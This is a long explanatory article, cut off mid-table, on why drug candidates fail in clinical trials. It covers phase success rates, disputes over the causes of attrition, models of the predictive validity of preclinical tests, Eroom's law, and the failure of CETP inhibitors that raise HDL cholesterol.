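# Why drug candidates that pass preclinical checks fail in clinical trials, and what limits faster biomedical discovery

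## How a drug reaches approval and how often candidates fail

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors may prescribe. Preclinical work comes before any test in people and uses computers, cells, tissues and animals, while clinical work consists of trials in volunteers and patients. A drug candidate is a molecule or other treatment that a developer has picked for testing in people and that no regulator has yet approved. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never win approval, even though they have passed their preclinical checks. The industry calls this share attrition.

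### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think contributes to the disease and that a drug could block or boost. Researchers then screen thousands of substances, sometimes millions, for ones that act on the target (American Physiological Society, *A Billion Dollar Gamble*, 2025). Chemists rework the few promising hits until they have a molecule that acts strongly on the target and lasts long enough in the body to be useful.

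Researchers then test the molecule in cells and animals to learn whether it helps in a model of the disease and at what dose it becomes harmful. This early laboratory and animal work typically takes 2 to 6.5 years, according to the MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. A guest columnist in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) points out that evidence of efficacy, meaning that the drug improves the disease, is not a stand-alone requirement before the first human trial, and suggests that efficacy models have predicted too poorly for regulators to rely on them. So a candidate that "passed its preclinical checks" has satisfied a regulator about safety, but may have satisfied only the company that owns it about efficacy.

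In the United States, the developer next sends its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. *Step 3*, an FDA guide for the public, describes the three phases of human trials that follow. Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are tested in patients from the start. Researchers adjust the dose to learn how much people can tolerate and what the drug does in the body. Phase 2 takes several months to two years and involves up to several hundred people with the disease. It gives the first real evidence of benefit, but the groups are too small to establish whether the drug works.

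Phase 3 is the large confirmatory stage, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Each trial has an endpoint, the outcome it is set up to measure, such as death, relapse or a symptom score. Larger trials are also more likely to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance that no case will appear in a trial that gives it to 300 people, and about a 5 per cent chance in one that gives it to 3,000.

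The developer then applies for approval, submitting all its data from the animal studies onward. Reviewers spend 6 to 10 months on a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency can ask for further studies before it decides. For a long time, it usually expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026, two senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one would be enough by default, given confirmatory evidence such as data from a related disease or from other drugs of the same class. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). However, one was already the most common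 number of studies supporting an approval from 2017 on, according to Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026), which covered every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024.

At their longest, these clinical stages add up to between seven and eight years, but the median time from first human trial to approval was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials.

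### Multiplying the odds

A candidate has to clear every stage, so its overall chance is the product of the separate pass rates. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives rates for 2014 to 2023 from the data firm Citeline. Here they are with a notional 1,000 candidates entering phase 1:

| Stage | Pass rate | Candidates entering | Candidates dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
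| Phase 1 | 47% | 1,000 | 530 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 470 | 338 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 132 | 59 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 72 | 6 |
| Approved | | 67 | |

Multiplying the success rates for the three trial phases and regulatory review (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92) gives 6.7 per cent, or about one candidate in fifteen. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, but more candidates fail in phase 1 because all of them go through it. Very few fail at regulatory review, and companies themselves stop most of the projects that fail.

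The familiar "one in ten" figure is slightly older. The overall success rate was 10.4 per cent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Much of the decline since then comes from phase 1, where the pass rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to under 40 per cent in the latest three years of the Citeline data. Replacing the 47 per cent phase 1 rate in the multiplication with 75 per cent, and keeping the other rates the same, gives an overall rate of 10.6 per cent.

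Norstella attributes part of the drop to biomarkers, measurable signs of a biological process such as a blood level or a scan result. Companies increasingly use them early on as surrogate endpoints, stand-ins for the outcome that patients care about, and stop developing drugs that do not change them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the remaining drugs should then do better in phase 2, and they have done somewhat worse. Norstella also points to harder diseases and to crowded markets, where companies drop drugs that will be neither first nor best. The decline may have paused, since Roland reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

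### Why published rates disagree

Published success rates range from under 6 per cent to over 20, and much of the spread comes from how people count. If a company tests one molecule against three cancers and wins approval for one of them, that is one success out of one when counting molecules, but one out of three when counting disease uses, which the industry calls indications. The two counts differ widely in practice. *Clinical Study Failures Vary Widely by Phase of Study and Therapeutic Class* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2013) reports an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which traced 812 abandoned compounds that had failed in a total of 1,369 indications.

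Unfinished projects distort failure rates in a subtler way. If 10 of 100 candidates have been approved, 50 have stopped and 40 are still in trials, subtracting approvals from entrants gives a failure rate of 90 per cent, but this counts every ongoing project as a failure. Leaving out the 40 gives 83 per cent, which is also wrong because failures tend to come early and approvals late. Multiplying the success rates of each phase avoids waiting for projects to finish, but it combines results from different generations of drugs. The median development time is 10 years, so most candidates that finished phase 3 in 2023 entered phase 1 long before the candidates now failing in phase 1.

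Estimated approval rates also depend on which drugs and companies are in the sample. Biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies made by living cells, had a 9.1 per cent chance of approval in 2011–2020, compared with 5.7 per cent for conventional small molecules, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. The estimated rate for large companies can be much higher than for the industry as a whole; one analysis of 18 leading firms found a rate of 14.3 per cent for 2006–2022.

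The FDA's guide gives rough, undated figures of 70, 33 and 25–30 per cent for the three phases. About 6 per cent of drugs that start phase 1 would get through phase 3 if these are successive pass rates, but more than a quarter would if they are shares of the drugs that started phase 1. A success rate is therefore of little use without a stated period, unit and starting point.

### Six decades of attrition

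The longest view comes from Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*. NAMs are new approach methodologies: non-animal tests based on human biology, such as miniature lab-grown tissues, chips lined with human cells, and computer models. The team searched PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature, sifted 2,147 records and kept 32 publications with original figures. Of these, 25 supplied 60 attrition rates for periods between 1963 and 2017, in groups of anything from 58 to 21,143 candidates. The team sorted the rates by decade and took the mean of each:

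| Decade | Mean attrition |
|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 89.7% |
| 1970s | 80.8% |
| 1980s | 79.5% |
| 1990s | 88.1% |
| 2000s | 90.7% |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 90.8% |

The decimals are not very reliable. The figures are unweighted averages, so a survey of 64 compounds counts as much as a database of thousands. The datasets also overlap, and nobody can work out by how much because the underlying publications do not name their drugs. Where a publication gave raw counts, the team subtracted approvals from entrants, which has the problem with ongoing projects just described. Reassuringly, the recent level agrees with the commercial databases.

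Filipova and colleagues report no detectable improvement since the 1960s. That is true when comparing the start and end of the series, but the quoted range of failure rates, "80 to 91 per cent", obscures the change in between. About one candidate in five reached approval in the 1980s and about one in eleven in the 2010s, so the chance of success roughly halved. Harder diseases, stricter regulators and the switch from company surveys to databases could all have contributed. The team deliberately left such causes out of its analysis, so we cannot tell from the synthesis how much each one mattered.

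The authors have a stake in the subject. Their affiliations include Doctors Against Animal Experiments and the European Coalition to End Animal Experiments, and five of the thirteen declared employment at companies that work on alternatives to animal experiments. These include Emulate, which makes organ chips, and PharmaInformatic, whose prediction software the article recommends. The authors registered their protocol in advance, and two reviewers extracted the data independently, though only one screened the titles and abstracts. Any bias probably had little effect on the attrition figures, since they agree with industry data, but the interpretation needs more care.

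### The reasons companies give

Most of the reasons developers give for stopping a drug fall into four groups. An efficacy failure means the drug did not improve the disease under trial conditions. A safety failure means it did unacceptable harm. An exposure failure means too little of the drug reached the blood or a tissue, or it did not stay there long enough, for example because the body absorbed too little of it or cleared it too fast. A commercial failure means the company no longer expects the drug to repay its costs.

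The reasons for failure differ by phase. Among drugs that entered trials between 2000 and 2009, the Tufts analysts found that commercial reasons accounted for 40.9 per cent of failures in phase 1, 27.3 per cent in phase 2 and 15.9 per cent in phase 3. Poor efficacy accounted for 50.9 per cent of phase 2 failures, and safety for 29.5 per cent of phase 3 failures. Across development as a whole, *From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory* (2026) attributes 40–50 per cent of failures to poor efficacy, about 30 per cent to toxicity, 10–15 per cent to poor drug-like properties (which include exposure) and about 10 per cent to commercial or strategic reasons. Poor efficacy is the most common reason in nearly every tally, but the order of the other reasons varies with the sample.

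Filipova and colleagues combined these groups into two. "Biological" covered safety, efficacy, exposure and similar properties that developers commonly assess in animals. "Non-biological" covered the rest, including reasons companies had not disclosed, which if anything lowers the biological share. Across 36 datasets from 17 publications, spanning 1963 to 2016, biological reasons accounted for 77 per cent of failures on average, and for at least 70 per cent in 27 of the datasets. The Tufts phase 1 figure conflicts with this less than it seems to, because although commercial reasons were the largest single group, 59 per cent of failures had some other explanation.

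### Groenen's objections

Groenen challenged the 77 per cent figure in a letter to the journal. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), the reply by Filipova, Fox and colleagues, quotes his central charge that they confused "the location of failure (a biological endpoint)" with its cause. For example, memory scores in an Alzheimer's trial might not improve because the target has nothing to do with the disease, a mouse experiment was misleading, the disease was too advanced for the patients to benefit, or the dose was too low. The table lists all of these failures as "efficacy".

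Groenen mainly blames human decisions, such as pursuing poorly validated targets and choosing the wrong diseases, patients, doses and endpoints. He also argues that attrition settles into an "economic equilibrium" even as tools improve, because companies try to abandon weak projects quickly, regulators raise their standards and the remaining biology gets harder. His best evidence is that exposure failures fell from about 40 per cent of attrition in 1991 to under 10 per cent in 2000, presumably because prediction improved. He takes this to mean that failures moved to other categories instead of going away. Average overall attrition was no lower in the 2000s than in the 1990s, which is at least consistent with his interpretation.

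In their reply, Filipova and colleagues say they set out to count reported reasons and did not measure how well any preclinical test predicts human results. They accept that trial decisions and economics contribute, but deny that Groenen has shown these to be the main explanation. They argue that the late-stage tally he cites (57 per cent efficacy, 17 per cent safety, 22 per cent commercial) does not show why the efficacy failures happened, and that his economic sources deal with the falling productivity of drug research, not the causes of attrition. They also note that the original researchers raised the shift of failures from exposure to other categories as a possibility but did not demonstrate it.

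On the count, the authors are right. On what one may infer from it, Groenen has the better of the argument, and the reply concedes much of his point by retreating to "reported reasons". The original article went further. Its summary describes the 77 per cent as "highlighting limits of animal testing", and its discussion traces persistent failure to preclinical evaluation that relies heavily on animals. The data cannot carry that, because animals are only one of the filters a candidate passes through. In a survey of 45 drug companies, 73 per cent used non-animal methods to validate targets and 58 per cent used them to judge a candidate's efficacy, as the European Animal Research Association reports in *Industry survey challenges the 90% failure rate of animal tests*. (The association supports animal research, so it has a stake as well.)

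*The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that makes the case for non-animal methods, offers a reasonable counterargument. When a drug fails in people because it lacks efficacy or is unexpectedly toxic, an animal model had indicated otherwise, so the failure is also a failure of prediction. This argument works well if the trial gave patients an exposure comparable to the animals' and treated a comparable stage of disease. If the trial did neither, it did not test the animal result.

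### Why the stated reason can mislead

The reason a drug candidate failed is often not stated. The Tufts analysts could establish one for only 410 of their 812 compounds, and the other 402 may have failed for different reasons.

When a company does give a reason for a failure, it usually describes only the last step in a chain of causes. For example, a drug may work in principle but cause nausea at high doses. The developer lowers the dose, too little drug reaches the diseased tissue, and the trial shows no benefit. The company reports a lack of efficacy, although a side effect is what kept the dose too low. Safety judgments also depend on benefit. Doctors accept harsh side effects from a drug that prolongs life in a deadly cancer but not from a hay fever pill, so a drug reported to have failed on safety may not have worked well enough to justify its harms.

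Commercial reasons are the most loosely defined. A company that drops a drug because three rivals are ahead may be making a purely business decision, or it may have seen phase 2 results too modest for the drug to compete. In the second case, a larger effect in patients would have kept the project going. A table of reasons lists both cases as commercial, and Filipova and colleagues would count both as non-biological.

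## How much a preclinical test can tell

How well preclinical tests separate good compounds from bad ones is a more basic issue than the individual reasons for failure. Predictive validity measures this as the correlation, across compounds, between a test's score and how useful each compound turns out to be in people. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks every compound correctly, and at 0 it does no better than chance. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, calculated how much predictive validity matters compared with the number of compounds tested.

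### Searching with an imperfect test

Scannell and Bosley treat drug research as a search through a very large set of compounds, nearly all of them useless. Each compound has a true usefulness in people, which nobody can observe in advance, and a score on some test, such as a cell culture, an animal study, a computer prediction or a committee's judgement. Researchers take forward the compounds that score above a cut-off. A compound succeeds if its true usefulness exceeds a separate threshold, which is higher when regulators are stricter and competing drugs are better.

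In the basic version, scores and usefulness both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the correlation between them is r. The cut-off and the number of compounds screened are one setting, because a company that wants only the top thousandth has to screen about 1,000 compounds for each one it takes forward. The three settings are therefore r, the number screened and the rarity of good compounds.

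Each test in a series multiplies the odds that a compound that passes is good. Suppose there is one good compound for every 1,000 bad ones, and a test passes half of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The odds improve tenfold, to 1 in 100. Three such tests bring the odds to about even, but they also reject seven out of every eight good compounds. This only works if the tests have different errors. Adding a second test that gives mostly the same results as the first, but predicts results in people poorly, can even make the final selection worse.

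One good test can also beat several mediocre ones. In one set of calculations, Scannell and Bosley let each test pass the top tenth of compounds. A single test with r = 0.9 required 14 compounds for each good one found. Two tests with r = 0.7 required 33, and three with r = 0.6 required 70.

### Quality against quantity

When scores and usefulness are both normal, measured in standard deviations from the average compound, they are related like this:

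usefulness = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise averages out to zero, so the expected usefulness of the top scorer among N compounds is r times the expected highest score. The highest score averages about 2.5 among 100 compounds and about 3.9 among 10,000. With r = 0.5, the top scorer's expected usefulness is therefore 1.25 among 100 compounds and 1.93 among 10,000. A company could get the same improvement from the original 100 compounds by raising r to 0.77, since expected usefulness is proportional to r but grows very slowly with N.

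A company cares less about the average than about the chance that the winner is good enough to become a drug. The last two columns below give that chance, assuming one compound in 1,000 is good enough.

| r | Expected usefulness, best of 100 | Expected usefulness, best of 10,000 | Chance of success, best of 100 | Chance of success, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
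| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.77 | 1.93 | 2.97 | 5% | 42% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 10% | almost 100% |

Screening 100 times more compounds raises the chance of success from 5 to 42 per cent with a good test, but hardly at all with a test that predicts almost nothing. Screening more compounds therefore helps most when the test is already good, as Scannell and Bosley also found.

But the table also shows that the slogan in their title doesn't always hold. Starting from r = 0.5 and 100 compounds, the larger screen raises the chance of success to 9 per cent, while the better test raises it only to 5 per cent, even though the two give the same average. Even a perfect test would raise it only to about 10 per cent, because nine out of ten sets of 100 compounds contain none that is good enough.

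Scannell and Bosley found that in larger searches, over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 increased the share of selected compounds that were good by more than screening ten times as many compounds did, and sometimes by more than screening a hundred times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one compound in 1,000 is good and researchers take the top one in 10,000. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, and achieving the same gain by screening alone would take about 40 times as many compounds.

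In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably a few hundred dyes in infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. In the late 1990s and early 2000s GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens, with up to 500,000 compounds each, against isolated bacterial proteins. It found no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth taking into trials. Suppose the correlation (r) between test results and actual usefulness was 0.8 for Domagk's test and 0.2 for the later ones. The best of 200 compounds in his test would then have an expected usefulness 2.2 standard deviations above average, against 1.1 for the best of ten million in the later screens. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but it is plausible that the mouse test was more predictive. Many compounds that act on an isolated protein cannot get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumps them out again, and a test in infected mice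 rejects such compounds.

The comparison is imperfect because the later companies wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their compound collections were poorly suited to antibiotics. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk also had a limited range of compounds, and that the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s using tests similar to his. The harder goal therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

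### How far to trust the model

The use of a bell curve is probably not the main weakness in Scannell and Bosley's analysis. When they repeated the analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar, and any differences were predictable.

The assumption that r is fixed is harder to defend. A compound can get a very high score because it works or because of a quirk of the test, for example if it glows in a test that measures light. Researchers should expect more of these false positives the closer they get to the top scores in a huge screen. A test's correlation may then be decent overall but poor among the top-scoring compounds. If so, the model overstates the value of large screens, and the case for better tests is stronger than the calculation suggests.

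The value of r also depends on the disease. Scannell and colleagues describe decades of cancer research that relied on fast-growing cell lines. The resulting drugs worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemias but did much less for most others. The cell lines had a high r for a few cancers and a low r for the rest, so an average across all cancers would not have described either group accurately.

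The model estimates the benefit of raising r by 0.1 but not the difficulty of doing so, which is its most important gap. If a company can buy a tenfold larger screen next year, while a better test needs 20 years of basic biology, the larger screen may be the sensible choice even though it achieves less. The model also applies only where good compounds are rare (under about 10 per cent), so it covers discovery and preclinical work but not late trials.

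### Eroom's law

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research had become less productive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall over the whole period. In 2012, Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips.

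The tools of drug research improved over the same period. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules in a year. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year while spending grew. He also warns that the series counts an approval in the 1960s as equal to one today, and a minor variant as equal to a breakthrough.

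The decline stopped around 2010, and yearly approvals have roughly doubled since. But many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each one has fewer eligible patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, estimates that a new drug costs over $3.5 billion and finds that the industry still faces challenges despite recent stabilisation. Financial returns do not show a clear recovery either. Excluding the new class of diabetes and obesity drugs, the consultancy Deloitte calculates a return on research spending of 2.9 per cent for 2025, down from 3.8 per cent the year before. But these returns vary widely from year to year. In Deloitte's long series, they fell from 6.8 per cent in 2021 to 1.2 per cent in 2022, mostly because COVID-19 products entered and then left the calculation.

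### Competing explanations for the decline

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, for example, predicted results in people well, so they led to effective ulcer drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the disease and the models. Research then moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the tests are poor. Poor tests don't produce the drugs that would make them redundant, so researchers keep using them. The average r of the tests in use therefore falls, which cancels out the gains from faster screening.

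Companies also lost their best test, trying a compound in patients early. Scannell and Singh (2025) write in *The predictive validity crisis* that "people are a pretty good model of people." Researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Stricter ethical standards and regulation ended much of this testing, for good reasons.

Stricter rules partly fit Scannell's argument about bad tests, because they can force researchers to rely on worse ones, and partly compete with it, because they also raise the standard a drug has to meet and the cost of each trial. Better existing drugs raise that standard too. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 per cent today, often at around a tenth of the original price. A new blood pressure drug therefore has to beat very good medicines that cost almost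 nothing. In his OECD essay, Scannell calls this accumulation of cheap generics arguably the most important cause, so he does not blame bad tests alone.

A success rate can fall because the bar for a good drug has risen or because the preclinical test has become less predictive, and the fall alone doesn't show which. Suppose a test's scores correlate with performance in patients at r = 0.5, and one compound in 1,000 is good enough. The compound that scores best out of 10,000 then has a 9 per cent chance of success. If the bar rises so that only one in 10,000 is good enough, the chance drops to about 2 per cent with the same test. It also drops to about 2 per cent if the bar stays the same and r falls to 0.3.

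The third rival explanation is that researchers have used up the easy targets, the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely specify what the fruit is and underrate how hard the old discoveries were. They also warn that the argument may be circular, since the only evidence that the remaining fruit is harder to reach is that research has become less productive. That's fair, but it also applies to their own theory, because nobody has a record of r over time and researchers mostly judge that a test was good because it led to drugs. The claim that we have used up the diseases with good tests is also a version of the low-hanging fruit theory, but it is more specific, and researchers could check it by measuring tests.

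Eroom's law is also hard to explain by tests alone. A halving every nine years amounts to about a sevenfold fall between the mid-1980s and 2010. The rise in attrition that Filipova and colleagues found accounts for only about a factor of two over that time, and for almost nothing over the whole period since the 1960s. Most of Eroom's law must therefore come from higher spending per candidate entering trials. Worse tests could have contributed to that spending if larger screens kept the success rate up while r fell, but stricter requirements and costlier trials seem a more natural explanation.

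Scannell and Singh also call poor models "false positive-generating devices" and argue that running them faster, with AI or otherwise, just produces failures faster. Under the 2016 model, though, screening more compounds and still taking forward only the best one never makes the chosen compound worse on average, as long as r is above zero. The problem arises when companies use the extra capacity to take more compounds forward. They seem to have done this, since the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), while yearly approvals only about doubled.

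### Why nobody knows r

Measuring r properly would require giving people a representative sample of compounds, including those the test rejected, and no one would allow that. Researchers see human results only for the compounds that passed, so they can count the false positives but not the good compounds they rejected.

This selection can make a test look either worse or better than it is. Suppose a test's scores would correlate with trial results at r = 0.5 across all compounds, but only the top-scoring 1 per cent go into trials. Among those, the correlation is only about 0.18 because their scores are all similarly high, so a useful test looks almost worthless. But if researchers check a test against approved drugs that had to pass it to reach the market, it will appear to identify every good drug.

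Nine in ten drug candidates fail in clinical trials, which shows that preclinical tests leave a lot of uncertainty. It doesn't show that the tests are bad, because they may still have removed much of the uncertainty there was before. If one compound in 1,000 would have worked and one in ten of the selected candidates does, the selection improved the odds about a hundredfold.

Even without selection, most diseases have had far too few drugs in trials to show which of two similar tests predicts better. Telling a test with r = 0.5 from one with r = 0.6 takes roughly 750 compounds per test by the usual statistical standards. Scannell and colleagues add that feedback takes years and sometimes decades, that many projects end for reasons unrelated to the test, and that companies have little incentive to investigate old failures.

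In the second part of Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell says researchers use a model mainly because the contract laboratory has it or their PhD supervisor used it. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers that companies gave to doctors before phase 1. Fewer than a third justified the choice of animal model used to test efficacy, and none compared that model with the alternatives.

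Scannell and colleagues recommend rating tests on observable features, such as how closely the biology matches the disease and whether the test measures something similar to the trial's endpoint. They also want experts to give a best guess for r with a range, and to run drugs with known human results through important tests. *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making* (Straccia, Azilagbetor and colleagues, 2026) found 19 formal rating schemes, but few had been checked against results in people. The accuracy of these schemes is therefore often unknown, as it is for the tests they rate, and a detailed score can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

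Researchers can judge a preclinical test more easily when they understand the cause of the disease well. In cystic fibrosis, a faulty channel in the cell membrane stops chloride from passing through normally. The company Vertex looked for drugs that restored the flow in patients' cells. The same channel controls salt in sweat, so a sweat test could show after a few days of treatment whether a drug was working in people. Because the cause was known, researchers could see that the cell test was a good one without checking it against hundreds of past drugs. Few common diseases have a single cause like this.

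### Paying for better tests

A better test can make a whole field of drug research possible. Researchers isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to screen drugs against it. A decade later, another team built replicons, shortened copies of the virus's genetic material that multiply reliably in cultured cells. Replicons lack parts of the real virus, but they contain the machinery the drugs needed to block. Companies used them to develop the first drugs that attack the virus directly, which replaced a harsh and often ineffective treatment with a quick cure.

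Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined r of all preclinical work by 0.1 could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering phase 1. That is nearly as much as the gain from doubling the profit on every approved drug. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on assumed costs, profits and rates of good compounds. Several of them also have a financial interest; Scannell's consultancy has clients that sell such tests. Still, the value could be far smaller and remain large compared with the roughly $100 million it costs, including failures, to bring a candidate to phase 1.

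Companies invest less in better tests than the tests' value seems to justify. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, partly blame the way investors value drugs. The standard method multiplies the eventual reward by the chance of passing each stage and subtracts the expected costs. But a stage can have a high pass rate because the drugs are good or because the test is uninformative, and the method treats both the same. Suppose two otherwise similar drugs each have a 40 per cent chance of passing phase 2, one in a trial with a noisy symptom score and the other in a trial with a precise measurement. Passing the second trial is much stronger evidence that a drug works, yet the standard calculation gives both drugs the same value unless someone adjusts the odds of passing later stages by hand.

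Mellnik and Scannell instead track a test's result, the result it would give without measurement error, and the drug's true potential for success. Each stage updates the estimate of that potential, and the next stage starts from the updated estimate. In their example, preclinical work and the three trial phases have r values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.8, and a drug starts with about a 5 per cent chance of being profitable. About 7.6 per cent of drugs pass every stage, and those have a 38 per cent chance of being profitable. If every r were zero, a drug that passed all four stages would still have a 5 per cent chance.

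They also find that gains shrink as tests improve. In a single-stage example, raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of a profitable drug by 18 per cent, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5 per cent. This may not hold for early screening. The stage in the example passes 39 per cent of drugs, so even a perfect test could improve the odds only about two and a half times. A screen that keeps one compound in 10,000 has much more room for improvement, so going from a good test to an excellent one can matter a great deal.

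Weak later tests can also reduce the benefit of better early ones, but the effect is small in the four-stage example. Raising the preclinical r from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the final odds by 7.6 per cent when a later stage is very poor and by 8.6 per cent when it is very good.

Even with better accounting, companies would have too little incentive to develop better tests, because they can patent a molecule but can't easily keep the benefits of a better test to themselves. Once a trial shows that a new target works, competitors can pursue it without having paid for the test that led to it. Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was profitable enough to cause a political row, while the replicons used to test such drugs got far less political attention. Better tests resemble what economists call public goods, which markets tend to undersupply. Public funding could pay for them, but Scannell and colleagues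 doubt that universities are set up for the expensive and often dull work of building, calibrating and maintaining tests over many years. They suggest that companies working on the same disease share the cost, which would also let them pool results from their failed drugs.

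## Drugs aimed at the wrong biological target

Many drugs fail even though they reach their target and change it as intended, because changing the target leaves patients no better off. Even if researchers could predict perfectly whether a compound will block its target in people, they would still need to know whether blocking it helps.

Some targets accompany the disease without causing it. Fever accompanies infection, for example, but lowering it with paracetamol doesn't kill any bacteria. Other targets helped cause the disease but no longer matter much by the time patients get the drug, just as giving up smoking doesn't remove a lung tumour. A target may also be one of many causes, and the others persist when a drug blocks it. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, gives the example of ANGPTL3 and ANGPTL4 in Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid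 Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026). These related proteins slow the removal of fat from the blood. If a drug blocks one, the other partly compensates, so the benefit may be modest.

A failed trial looks much the same in all these cases, but researchers should respond to each differently. They should drop a target that accompanies the disease without causing it, and address the other two problems by treating patients earlier or combining drugs.

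### Raising HDL cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) deposits it in artery walls, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) can carry some of it back to the liver. For decades, researchers saw that people with more HDL cholesterol had fewer heart attacks, so they looked for a way to raise it. They found a target, cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

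The early evidence for blocking CETP was encouraging. Researchers discovered in 1990 that people with an inherited lack of the protein had very high HDL and apparently less heart disease, according to the review *Obicetrapib*. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking it also prevented clogged arteries in rabbits. The first drug of the class, Pfizer's torcetrapib, raised HDL by up to 90 per cent in healthy volunteers.

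Pfizer then ran ILLUMINATE, a trial in 15,067 patients with heart disease or diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. *Unravelling HDL* reports that HDL rose by 72 per cent and LDL fell by about 25 per cent, but the torcetrapib group had 25 per cent more cardiovascular events. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths. In a group of about 7,500 people, that is roughly 90 extra events and 30 extra deaths.

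Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. In an earlier imaging trial of 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol, systolic pressure rose by 2.8 mm Hg and artery walls were no thinner than on placebo, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. According to *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function*, researchers traced the rise to hormones that make the body retain salt, which torcetrapib stimulates by a route unrelated to CETP. The clearest evidence was that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

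This side effect may not explain the whole failure. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review sceptical of the HDL theory, calculates that torcetrapib should have cut deaths by 25 per cent by lowering LDL and by another 75 per cent by raising HDL. It takes deaths to have risen by 25 per cent instead, which means the side effect would have had to add about 125 per cent. This estimate is rough, partly because the 25 per cent rise was in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and partly because 550 days gave the improved cholesterol levels little time to prevent either. The review's stronger evidence is dalcetrapib, a later drug of the same class that did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths.

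Companies took four CETP inhibitors through large outcome trials:

| Drug | Trial, year published | Patients | HDL | LDL | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | little change | no difference |
| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | no difference |
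| Anacetrapib | REVEAL, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | −17 to −41%, depending on the assay | 9% fewer (coronary) |

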